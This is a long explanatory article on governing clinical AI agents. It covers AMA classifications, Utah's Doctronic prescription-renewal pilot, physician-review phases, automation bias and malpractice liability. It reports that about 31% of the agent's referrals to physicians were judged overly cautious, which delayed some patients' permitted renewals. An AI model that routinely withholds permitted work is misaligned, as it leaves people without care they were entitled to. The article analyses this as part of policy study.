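Errors in paperwork can also harm patients, sometimes years later. If a visit note leaves out a penicillin allergy, another doctor may rely on that note and prescribe the drug.

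The hospital then decides whether the agent drafts, recommends or acts. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* places the main safety boundary between suggesting an action and executing it, and warns that academic medical centers designed most of their governance for AI that only advises.

Under existing AMA policy H-480.931, the greater the potential harm, the earlier in a patient's care a physician should apply clinical judgment. The policy also calls for a "qualified human" who can intervene, defined as a licensed physician able to provide the same service without AI, so a nurse who receives an agent's alert would not qualify. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), a resolution that a member submitted to the AMA's section for private-practice physicians, reprints the policy.

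### The AMA's billing codes and Liu and Liu's scale

The AMA publishes Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the set of codes that US doctors use to bill for their services. Its Appendix S sorts medical software into three classes by the work the software does:

- **Assistive** software detects relevant data without analyzing it or drawing conclusions.
- **Augmentative** software analyzes or measures data and produces something clinically meaningful, which a physician or other qualified professional still has to interpret.
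- **Autonomous** software interprets data and reaches a clinical conclusion without a professional's involvement at the time.

The autonomous class has three levels. At level I, the software offers a diagnosis or treatment options, and a professional must act to carry them out. At level II, the software starts to carry them out but alerts a professional, who can override it. At level III, it starts treatment, and a professional who disagrees must act to stop it.

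Liu and Liu's scale, which runs from A0 to A4, classifies who authorizes the action, whereas the AMA's Appendix S mainly classifies who interprets the data. For example, CPT has a code for software that reports diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina without a doctor reading the images. Appendix S would class that software as autonomous, but on Liu and Liu's scale it only advises, because it doesn't treat patients.

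Appendix S suits image analysis better than it suits orders and prescriptions, so applying it to an agent takes some interpretation. For the woman on lisinopril, the two systems might come out like this:

| Task | A serious error, and when someone would notice | AMA billing class | Liu and Liu's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting her visit note | A missing allergy, perhaps years later | Assistive if it only records the visit, augmentative if it adds an assessment | A0, or A1 if it suggests treatment |
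| Ordering her potassium test | A test never ordered, perhaps at her next visit | Autonomous, level II or III | A3 |
| Preparing her renewal for a doctor's approval | A drug she should have stopped, if the doctor checks | Autonomous, level I | A2 |
| Sending her renewal without approval | The same, up to 90 days later | Autonomous, level II or III | A3 |

The third row could easily cause confusion, because a vendor could truthfully call the product autonomous under the AMA's billing classes while a hospital truthfully tells patients that a doctor approves every prescription. Neither classification system includes the severity of an error, so a hospital also needs the second column.

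### What Utah allows Doctronic's agent to do

Utah has the best-documented case of an agent moving from A2 to A3. In January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce announced a program for AI prescription renewals with Doctronic, which offers a free medical chatbot and $39 video visits with doctors (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*). Medical Economics (2026) reported that, according to state officials, no state had previously approved a program in which AI legally takes part in renewal decisions.

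The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the word "Draft" in the title, the parties signed it in October 2025. It runs for 12 months from the last signature and can be extended once, by up to 12 months. State regulators agreed not to enforce certain licensing and telehealth rules against Doctronic during that time, as long as the company follows its safety plan. The Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) that federal law doesn't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signaled it won't intervene.

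A patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The software compares the label with records from Surescripts, a network that carries prescription histories, and passes the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule. The patient then answers questions about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and any blood tests she was due for. If her answers fit the software's guidelines, it renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug or change a treatment plan, and the patient must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

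The agreement lists 192 permitted drugs, including antidepressants, birth control pills and lisinopril. Many, such as melatonin and vitamin E, are available without a prescription. The list leaves out controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics.

The state also says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This seems inconsistent with the inclusion of lisinopril, for which doctors normally check potassium and kidney function, and levothyroxine (number 110), for which they normally check thyroid levels. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), from May, repeats the state's claim and then proposes requiring laboratory results for several drugs on the list.

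That memorandum mainly concerns a bigger gap, in the patient information available to the agent. The clinic's agent in the lisinopril example reads the woman's medical record, but Doctronic's agent may have only her pharmacy history and her own answers. Pharmacy records show that she collected her pills, but not that she had a high potassium result or that a hospital doctor advised her last month to stop taking them.

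The state considered requiring access to the patient's medical record or a free telehealth appointment, encouraging patients to accept one of these, or changing nothing. It recommended encouragement. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a requirement might exclude some of the people the program is meant to help. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill, often of 30 days, without getting a prescriber's approval or seeing the full record.

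The memorandum acknowledges that the comparison with pharmacists has limits. A pharmacist talks to the patient in person and may know her. In addition, the program exists to treat long-term illness, where old test results matter most.

After members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns, the state proposed tighter rules for particular drugs:

- Flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, would come off the list, along with similar drugs.
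- For the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the agent would ask about bleeding, new drugs and planned procedures before each refill, and any "yes" would go to a physician. The patient would also see a physician at about day 90.
- The agent could not renew short, tapering courses of steroids such as prednisone. Patients on long-term prednisone would see a physician at day 60 and then every quarter.
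- For chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug, the patient would need a basic blood panel on file within 30 days of the first refill.

These rules are sensible, but they cover only the drugs critics happened to name. Spironolactone is also on the list and, like lisinopril, can raise potassium. Patients sometimes take both, but the state proposed no extra check for spironolactone.

### How physicians' review shrinks

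The agreement reduces physicians' involvement in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before the pharmacy receives the prescription |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterward |
| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterward |

The 250 patients are the total for the whole program, although some press accounts give that number for each class of drug. In phase two, the signed agreement requires physicians to review every case, whereas Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a check of 10% of cases. The state can amend the safety plan in writing, but the signed terms place the 10% check in phase three.

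Utah Department of Commerce officials wrote in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before it leaves phase one. The agreement lists what to measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but doesn't set the scores needed to pass. Some measures aren't about safety, such as the share of requests the AI approves, which would rise if the AI became careless.

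In every phase, the agent, the patient and the pharmacist can each bring in a physician. The agent must refer a case to one when it finds conflicting information, a complicated history or a possible drug complication. The patient can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist sees a label identifying the renewal as AI-generated and can send the renewal to a Doctronic physician.

Utah's agreement with Doctronic does not require malpractice insurance, though the company must have adequate financial resources and cover state agencies' losses if the program leads to claims against them. Doctronic has said that it bought insurance covering the AI. The AMA goes further than Utah, since its policy is that developers of autonomous clinical systems should carry appropriate liability insurance. Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice, and in May the state proposed removing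 that clause.

### What the first months showed

Doctronic's main evidence before the program was a company study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of them, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Those visits involved new complaints, so the study provides little evidence of how well the AI can judge whether a patient should stay on a drug she has taken for years.

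About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. When the AI and the physicians disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk to the patient as minor-to-moderate at worst. The state had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

Fierce Healthcare gives figures for the first five months, all from phase one. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician asked for more information, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two supported the renewal in 97% of cases. The AI referred the other 28% of requests to a physician, and reviewers considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious.

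For every 1,000 requests, that works out to about 720 recommended renewals. The first physician questioned 65 of these, and neither physician supported 22. Another 87 patients waited for a physician when the reviewers thought they didn't need to. So the agent was too cautious more often than it was clearly too lenient, which is the safer error for most of these drugs.

The 97% figure is generous, though, because a second physician looked only at renewals that the first had questioned. If the AI and the first physician both missed a problem, the case counted as agreement and nobody looked again. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has started an independent review, which will be more useful if its physicians also reexamine a random set of the approved cases.

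Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. That would spare some patients a delay but change the behavior that physicians had just checked.

### How doctors and the AMA responded

In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The board called on the state to suspend the program immediately. The state refused the next day, saying that a physician still reviewed every decision. That was a fair answer about phase one, but the board was worried about later phases. The two sides have since formed a working group.

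In a May letter, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) warned that such programs make human review "episodic rather than continuous." In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, Michelle Mello of Stanford defends the experiment as worth serious study. She points out that many long-term prescriptions barely change from year to year, and that doctors who renew them by email aren't paid for it. Rural patients may also have nobody to ask. These are good reasons to automate part of the work, but they apply equally to an agent that stays in phase one and prepares each renewal for a doctor to approve.

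Tyroch, an AMA member, proposed a resolution that cited Doctronic and called for the association to write model legislation against substituting AI for a physician in prescribing or managing care. The House of Delegates passed a milder resolution in June. According to a news report reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2026), it directs the AMA to seek laws requiring AI tools to respect continuity of care and follow the treating physician's direction.

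Utah went further in October, when it added three pilots covering first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*). The acne service, from Nolla Health, has three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The pilots could eventually let AI provide drugs and care plans without human review, according to Vaidya (2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*).

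### Approving, sampling and waiting for exceptions

People describe all of these arrangements as physician oversight, but they protect patients in different ways.

A physician who must approve each action can catch errors before they reach the patient. In theory, this is the strongest protection, but it also takes the most physician time. At two minutes each, approving 1,000 prescription renewals takes more than 33 hours.

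Sampling takes far less physician time because physicians review only some of the decisions, usually after the fact. Suppose an agent renews 2,000 prescriptions in a month and makes ten harmful errors. If physicians review a random 5% of the renewals, each error has a 95% chance of being missed, and the chance of missing all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Reviewing 10% lowers it to 35%. Even when the sample includes an error, the patient may have been taking the pills for weeks, so sampling helps later patients more than that one.

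Under supervision by exception, the agent handles ordinary cases and refers the unusual ones. This lets physicians spend their time where they are most likely to be useful, but only if the agent recognizes the unusual cases. A 35-year-old on lisinopril who doesn't yet know she is pregnant will answer every question honestly without triggering a referral. Too many referrals are also a problem, because physicians might start to hurry. At Utah's referral rate of 28%, an agent with 1,000 requests a day would send them 280.

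Phase three in Utah combines review of a random sample with review of exceptions. This is better than either alone because the sample can include cases that the agent wrongly considered ordinary. A hospital could improve on it by sampling more heavily from higher-risk patients, such as those with kidney disease.

### Whether clinicians catch the errors

Having a person approve each action only works if that person notices mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over one's own judgment or other evidence, makes that less likely.

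In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether 20 primary care physicians would catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts in a simulated inbox contained deliberate errors. The physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors and sent between 35% and 45% of the flawed drafts unedited.

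If physicians missed errors in renewals at that rate, their approval would protect patients much less than it appears to. An agent that makes a harmful error in one renewal out of 200 would still harm one patient in 300, even though a doctor signed every prescription. Renewals may be easier to check than messages because they are shorter and more alike, but they are also more monotonous, so the true miss rate could be higher or lower.

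Training doesn't seem to remove physicians' tendency to accept wrong AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. One group could consult sound AI advice on six written cases, while the other group's advice contained errors in three of them. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The second group evidently rejected some of the bad advice, or it would have scored much lower.

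Both studies were small and used simulated patients, but their findings agree. They also affect how to interpret Utah's results, because automation bias may explain some of the 91% agreement if Doctronic's reviewers saw the AI's recommendation before deciding. A clinic can test for this bias by adding a few known errors to the queue and counting how many its doctors catch. It can also have doctors record their own decision on some cases before they see the agent's.

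Reviewers can also be too cautious. In Utah, when the first physician delayed a renewal to ask for more information, the second physician usually disagreed with the request. Some of the delay patients experienced therefore came from the human review.

### What happens to their skills

Reliance on AI may also make clinicians worse at working without it. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four centers in Poland, some before the centers introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen and some after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after.

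The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. It also covered only a few months on either side. But a decline that large is worrying in doctors who had each done thousands of procedures.

The skill of deciding whether to renew lisinopril probably fades more slowly than that of spotting a small growth on a moving image. The greater risk may be to new doctors. If they train in a clinic where the agent handles every ordinary renewal, they will see only the exceptions and may never learn what an ordinary patient looks like. The AMA's policy depends on a qualified human who could do the job unaided, and fewer physicians will meet that definition each year if agents take over enough of the work. Clinics could slow this by having doctors handle some renewals alone every month, though that would use up some of the time the agent saves.

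### An assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker

In June 2026 the House of Delegates adopted policies that treat AI as "an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker," in the AMA's summary. Taken literally, that conflicts with a framework for agents that assume clinical functions, because an agent that sends a prescription renewal no doctor has seen has decided that the patient should keep taking the drug. An older AMA policy, H-480.931, supports this reading. It calls for physicians to intervene at specified points during the decision, so reviewing a sample of renewals at the end of the month would be too late. It also bars AI from generating records, communications or other content on a physician's behalf without that physician's final review, and a prescription in a doctor's name arguably counts as such content. On this reading, rules for how an agent earns authority are irrelevant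 because the delegates have already refused to grant any.

The October framework may be consistent with the June policies, which concern clinical decision support tools and insurers' coverage decisions. Their explicit opposition to "autonomous or semiautonomous" systems applies to insurers that use AI in place of a physician's review. The delegates also ordered a study of autonomous AI at the same meeting, which suggests they did not think they had ruled it out. H-480.931 allows "few exceptions" to its requirement for a human in the loop, and another AMA policy discusses developers of autonomous systems for screening, diagnosis and treatment. The AMA's own billing codes include an autonomous service. The October framework could therefore be a way to decide which agents should be exceptions.

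The word "assistive" doesn't settle the matter. Appendix S uses it for software that detects data without analyzing it. By that definition, the score that puts the woman's risk of a heart attack or stroke at 12% is more than assistive, and the delegates can hardly have meant to ban it. They must have meant the word in its everyday sense, which can cover a lot of software that acts within limits a doctor has set.

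A better test, from the June resolution, is whether an AI tool works at the direction of the treating physician. The clinic's agent can pass this test at A3. The woman's own doctor chose lisinopril, set the potassium limits and receives the exceptions, so the agent is carrying out that doctor's decision. The consistent reading is stronger here, provided the doctor set the limits for patients like her and didn't just accept the vendor's defaults.

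Doctronic's agent would fail the test in phase three. The agreement protects clinicians who have no direct contact with the patient and whose only role in a renewal is to be the named prescriber. Such a doctor isn't directing the patient's treatment in any ordinary sense. An agent that writes first prescriptions for acne without review would be even further from the policy, because no doctor would have made an earlier decision for it to carry out.

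The AMA could remove much of the conflict by having its House of Delegates define the "few exceptions" and requiring each one to meet the framework's evidence requirement. A rural clinic with no doctor would still be the hardest case, because its patients have the most to gain from an agent that can renew lisinopril on its own, but they have no treating physician to direct it.

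## Who is liable when an agent harms a patient

An injured patient usually sues the treating physician first. American malpractice law developed around clinicians who make a decision and then have to defend it. When an agent renews a prescription by itself, no clinician made that decision, so the patient has to look for someone else at fault.

Suppose a 76-year-old man takes 20 mg a day of the blood thinner rivaroxaban because his irregular heartbeat could cause a clot and then a stroke. A new blood test shows his kidneys have lost about half their function. Since the kidneys remove part of the drug from the blood, he should now take 15 mg. His clinic's agent misses the result and renews the old dose for 90 days. Five weeks later he has a brain bleed that leaves him unable to live alone. His losses come to $2 million.

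No federal statute specifies who must compensate a patient harmed by an AI agent. A state court would apply rules that judges and legislatures made for doctors, hospitals and manufacturers, mostly before anyone sold software that could send a prescription.

### Negligence by the physician

To win a negligence case against his doctor, the man has to prove that the doctor owed him a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and injured him by doing so. He has to show that each point is more likely than not. The standard of care is what a reasonably competent clinician would have done in the same situation, and juries usually learn this from other doctors who testify as experts. A bad result alone doesn't prove negligence, because some people bleed even on the correct dose.

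If the agent only prepared the renewal and his doctor approved it, the case is close to ordinary malpractice. The kidney result was in the record, and the doctor signed a prescription for the wrong dose. An expert would probably testify that a competent doctor checks kidney function before renewing rivaroxaban. The doctor could point out that software drafted the prescription, but that would be about as weak a defense as saying that a nurse drafted it.

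If the agent sent the prescription renewal on its own, the doctor took no action that day that a jury could call careless. The patient's lawyer would have to base the claim on an earlier decision, such as enrolling a patient with weakening kidneys or accepting the vendor's default limits. Experts would struggle to say what a competent doctor does in that position because so few doctors have been in it.

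The standard of care may also come to include AI, a possibility raised in Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025). If agents start to catch kidney problems that doctors overlook, a doctor could be negligent for refusing to use one. The same publication's *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* covers an article in *JAMA Health Forum* that describes doctors' position as "no-win" because health systems expect them to rely on tools whose workings they can't see, while they remain fully accountable for the results.

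### The hospital's liability for its staff and systems

An employer has to pay for harm caused by its employees' negligence at work, even if its managers did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. If the man's doctor is an employee of the clinic and was negligent, the clinic also owes the man money.

Vicarious liability requires a negligent person, though, and in law an agent is not a person. When it acts alone, there may be no employee whose mistake the clinic has to pay for. A court could treat the agent like a nurse for this purpose, making the clinic liable for any renewal that a careful nurse would have held back, but patients can't count on courts to do that.

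Hospitals also have duties of their own. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a hospital whose staff had failed to act while a young football player's broken leg deteriorated in its cast. Courts in many states now expect hospitals to keep their equipment safe, check that their doctors are competent, and enforce sensible policies. If an agent harms a patient, a lawyer might ask whether the clinic tested the agent on its own patients, read the developer's warnings, and checked the agent's work after updates.

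Stanford law professor Michelle Mello uses a hospital case to teach liability in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*. The hospital's software scans 60 factors in each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts a nurse when the predicted risk of sepsis reaches 25%. It replaced a screening that nurses gave every patient at the start of a shift. A patient whose predicted risk is 20% now produces no alert. If he turns out to have sepsis, the nurse may have done exactly what the hospital told her, and his strongest claim may be against whoever chose the 25% threshold and dropped the old screening.

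### Product liability for the developer

A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. The defect can be in how the company made one item, in the design all the items share, or in the warnings. Every copy of a program is identical, so cases about software mostly concern design and warnings.

Courts disagree about whether software is a product. Many have treated it as a service or as information, which leaves the patient to prove that the developer was negligent, but this is changing. In 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI to the extent that they concerned the design of its app rather than the ideas it expressed. Martin Hilbert, who studies information technology at the University of California, Davis, sees a trend toward holding companies responsible for what their AI systems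 do, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026).

Case law on medical software is sparse. For a 2024 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Mello and Neel Guha searched through about 800 decisions and found 51 that dealt with physical injuries linked to software. Few of those 51 decisions involved modern AI.

Bettelheim describes a wrongful death suit in Alabama over a tool that screened people for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Any developer of advisory software can put that term in its contracts, and most have good reason to. The defense would be weaker for an agent that acts alone, because a company that sells software to renew prescriptions without a doctor can hardly argue that a doctor made the final decision on each one.

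A similar problem arises with the duty to warn. In most states, a drug or device maker only has to warn the doctor about risks, and the doctor is expected to tell the patient what they need to know. If the developer warned the clinic that its agent can't read scanned laboratory reports, it may have met that duty, even though no doctor had the warning in mind when the agent renewed the man's rivaroxaban.

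Developers of agents lack a defense that makers of some implants have. The Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic* protects manufacturers from many state-law lawsuits over devices that went through the FDA's most demanding review. Hardly any clinical agents have been through an FDA review of any kind.

### What is hard to prove about software

Glenn Cohen, a Harvard Law School professor, expects patients to have difficulty showing fault in an AI product. He co-authored a 2025 report from a summit hosted by the medical journal *JAMA*. Medical Brief's *Potential of medical liability pitfalls with increasing AI use* reports that his concerns include access to information about how the product works, alternative designs, and causation.

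To show what went wrong, the man's lawyer first needs to get records of what the agent opened, which version was running, and what settings the clinic had chosen. This information may be split among the clinic, the developer, and the supplier of the underlying model. The developer may object that its instructions to the model are trade secrets, and the supplier may have retired the model by the time a judge rules on that. Even if the old version still runs, a language model can respond differently to the same input, so repeating the renewal won't necessarily reproduce the mistake. The best evidence is a log that the agent wrote at the time, and a clinic should keep such logs for as long as patients can sue.

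In most states, a patient who claims a design defect also has to describe a reasonable alternative design that would have prevented the injury. An expert can point to a missing blade guard on a saw, but nobody can point to the part of a language model that caused it to miss a kidney result. This may be less of an obstacle with agents than with diagnostic tools, because an agent's actions pass through ordinary software. The developer could have added a fixed rule that blocks any renewal of rivaroxaban unless the record contains a recent kidney result in the right range. Such a rule is inexpensive to build and easy for a jury to understand.

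Causation is hard to prove, because the man has to show that the wrong dose more likely than not caused his bleed. Suppose that 2 in 100 men like him would have a serious bleed in a year on the correct dose, and 3 in 100 would on the higher dose. Two of those three would have bled anyway, so the chance that the wrong dose caused a given bleed is one in three, and the man loses. In general, if the error multiplies the risk by *R*, the chance that it caused the injury is (*R* − 1)/*R*, which is more than 50% only when *R* is greater than 2. If the higher dose had raised the risk to 5 in 100, the chance would be 60%.

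He could still win his case with other evidence, such as an emergency room blood sample, which might show far more of the drug than a normal dose produces. But an agent could make thousands of small dosing errors and injure dozens of people without any of them being able to prove that an error caused their injury.

Cohen also expects the defendants to blame one another and to have contracts that shift the losses between them. Mello is more confident in the courts, which she considers well equipped to resolve these issues. But according to Medical Brief, she worries that they will take time and reach inconsistent results at first, and that the uncertainty raises costs for everyone who develops or adopts AI.

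### The AMA's liability framework

On October 29, 2026, about two weeks after its framework for agents, the AMA published a framework on liability for clinical AI in general. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes it as an issue brief that gives distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers, and the organizations that deploy the tools. In the brief, the AMA argues that physicians should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from clinical AI when so much of its development and deployment is outside their control.

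The October 29 document is the AMA's answer to the accountability question in the earlier framework. Muoio likewise describes it as a more detailed breakdown that builds on the guidance for organizations.

*AI and the Practice of Medicine*, a report from the Center for Digital Health and AI, examines what the AMA calls fundamental questions, including physicians' responsibility. The liability framework sets out the AMA's position on who should bear the loss, and its announcement calls for clear accountability. A physician may be responsible for overseeing an agent and owe a harmed patient an honest account of what happened, without owing the patient money.

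The AMA divides responsibility according to a principle it adopted years earlier. Under policy H-480.939, which the AMA reprinted in its June resolution on AI, liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent the harm. Together with the laws the AMA called for in November 2026, the policy makes fairly clear what each party would be liable for.

**Physicians** would be responsible for their own use of a tool. According to Bettelheim, the AMA wants state and federal laws to protect them if they use an AI product as intended and it still injures a patient. One of the AMA's examples is an AI system that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, which the physician may be unable to verify. The man's missing kidney result is such a case.

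**Developers** would be liable for failures of the system itself. The 2018–2019 policies already asked developers of autonomous systems to accept liability for system failure and misdiagnosis. In November the AMA also called for laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Insurance matters to patients because a small, uninsured software company could go bankrupt after one $2 million verdict.

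The AMA would hold hospitals, health systems, insurers and vendors responsible if they required the use of a particular product and it caused a harmful error. Defining "required" will take some work, because a clinic could tell its doctors that the agent is optional but schedule so many appointments that nobody has time to renew prescriptions by hand.

The older policy also covers contracts that forbid users to discuss a system's flaws or the harm it has done. The AMA holds that anyone who enforces such a clause should assume liability for the harm. That would help only a little with the problem of access, because a developer can refuse to hand over its logs even without such a clause.

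### Indemnification clauses

Even if a court decides that the developer owes the man most of his $2 million, the clinic may have to pay it if their contract has an indemnification clause, in which one party agrees to cover another's legal losses. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework targets these clauses in vendors' contracts, presumably because they let a vendor that the law holds responsible pass the cost to its customers.

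Suppose the jury assigns 70% of the fault to the developer and 30% to the clinic. The table shows how four different contracts would divide the same verdict.

| What the clinic and the developer agreed | Clinic pays | Developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| No indemnification | $600,000 | $1,400,000 |
| The clinic covers all of the developer's losses | $2,000,000 | $0 |
| The developer covers the clinic's losses, up to $250,000 | $350,000 | $1,650,000 |
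| The developer covers all of the clinic's losses | $0 | $2,000,000 |

The man receives $2 million under each contract if whoever owes it can pay. He never signed the contract, so he keeps his right to sue. In the second row, he might not collect the $2 million if the clinic is small and the developer has already spent its money. Later patients are also worse off, because a developer that pays nothing for its mistakes has less reason to fix them.

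The clause in the second row is especially dangerous for doctors in private practice. Malpractice insurance often excludes liability that a doctor took on by contract, so a doctor who clicked "I agree" on a vendor's standard terms might have to pay the developer's share personally. Courts in many states read these clauses narrowly when a company uses them to make someone else pay for its own negligence, but they often enforce a clearly written clause between two businesses.

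Large hospitals can negotiate better terms. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*, a law firm's guide, describes hybrid clauses under which the vendor pays for losses caused by errors in the model's design and training, and the hospital pays for those caused by errors in deployment and oversight. The parties may also negotiate a higher liability cap for patient harm than for ordinary breaches, or a "supercap" for high-risk uses. A hybrid clause comes close to what the AMA wants, but it works only if the parties can trace an error to its source, so the hospital should insist on access to the logs in the same contract.

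### The missed kidney result under both schemes

Liability in the blood-thinner case depends on who could have stopped the renewal. The table assumes that the man can prove the wrong dose caused his bleed, and it applies the AMA's positions to facts that the AMA has not discussed.

| What happened | Under current law | Under the AMA's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor approved the renewal with the new kidney result on the screen | The doctor is probably negligent, and the clinic pays as employer | The same, since the doctor could have stopped it |
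| The doctor approved it, but the screen showed last year's normal result | The doctor may be liable for not opening the laboratory page, and the developer for its design | Mainly the developer, or the clinic if it required the tool |
| No doctor saw it, and the clinic had ignored a warning that the agent can't read scanned results | The clinic, for breaching its own duty | The clinic |
| No doctor saw it, and an overnight update had stopped the agent from reading kidney results | The developer, if the man can prove a defect | The developer, with insurance to pay him |

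The two schemes lead to the same result in the first and third cases, and the AMA's would change the second case the most. Today a jury would hear one expert testify that a careful doctor always opens the laboratory page and another that nobody does so for 60 renewals in an afternoon, and could believe either one. Under the law the AMA wants, the doctor would have a defense if the tool was supposed to display the latest result and the doctor used it as the developer intended.

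In the fourth case, the same party is liable under each scheme, but the man would be better off under the AMA's because there would be money to collect. He would still have to show what the update did. The performance data that must be disclosed might show that the error rate jumped that week, but not that his own renewal was one of the errors.

Other people could also have intervened. Suppose the agent noticed the kidney result and alerted a nurse, who closed the alert without reading it. The agent worked as designed, and the clinic is liable for its nurse under either scheme. If the clinic had sent her 280 alerts that day, its staffing decision looks worse than her mistake. If the alert went to an inbox that nobody had opened since August, the clinic was plainly careless even though no individual was careless that day.

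The contract then determines who bears the loss. If the clinic agreed to cover all of the developer's losses, it pays for the harm caused by the defective update in the fourth case, even though it could not have prevented it. This is the strongest argument for the AMA's opposition to such clauses. The clause does little harm in the third case, because the clinic was at fault anyway.

### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

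Most malpractice cases settle before trial, but lawyers base the settlements on what they think a jury would decide. Two experiments give some idea of how juries would decide.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave a representative sample of 2,000 US adults one of four versions of a story in which a doctor's treatment harmed a patient. An AI system recommended either the standard treatment or an unusual one, and the doctor either followed or rejected its advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor's decision more reasonable if the doctor followed the advice than if the doctor rejected it. When it recommended an unusual treatment, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care had no similar advantage.

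The second experiment, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard, Bruno and colleagues, 2025), assigned 1,334 US adults to read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer on a scan, and varied what the AI had found. The figures are the percentages of participants who sided with the patient.

| What the AI found | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
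|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI caught it, and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |

An AI that made the same mistake helped the radiologist very little, and the difference from using no AI was not statistically significant. Overruling an AI that turned out to be right hurt the radiologist considerably. The radiologist fared better when participants learned how often the AI was wrong, though the effect was clearer for the brain bleed than for the cancer.

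Participants in both experiments read short summaries and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear days of testimony and deliberate together. Neither experiment included an agent that acted autonomously. Still, the results suggest how doctors who supervise agents might protect themselves. If the agent flags the man's renewal and his doctor overrides the flag, the log will be the strongest evidence against the doctor at trial. A cautious doctor will therefore follow the agent's warnings even when they are wrong, which protects the doctor but delays drugs that some patients should have had on time.

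### Whether the AMA is protecting its members

The headline of Bettelheim's article describes the AMA as wanting a "liability shield," and the association's record gives that description some support. In its 2023 principles, the AMA promised to keep advocating for limits on physicians' liability for using AI. When federal regulators required doctors to make "reasonable efforts" to find and reduce discrimination by clinical algorithms, the AMA supported the ban on discrimination but strongly opposed any new liability for physicians, according to its *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*. In comments on the White House's AI action plan, the AMA again asked for limits on physicians' liability for AI errors, arguing that fear of liability makes doctors hesitate to adopt the technology.

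The AMA replies that responsibility should fall on whoever has control. A doctor can't inspect the training data, delay an update or change what the agent reads, so making the doctor pay for the resulting failures won't prevent them. The developer can prevent them, and will prevent more of them if it has to pay. This is a standard argument in the economics of law that isn't specific to doctors, and it would be just as sound coming from a patients' group.

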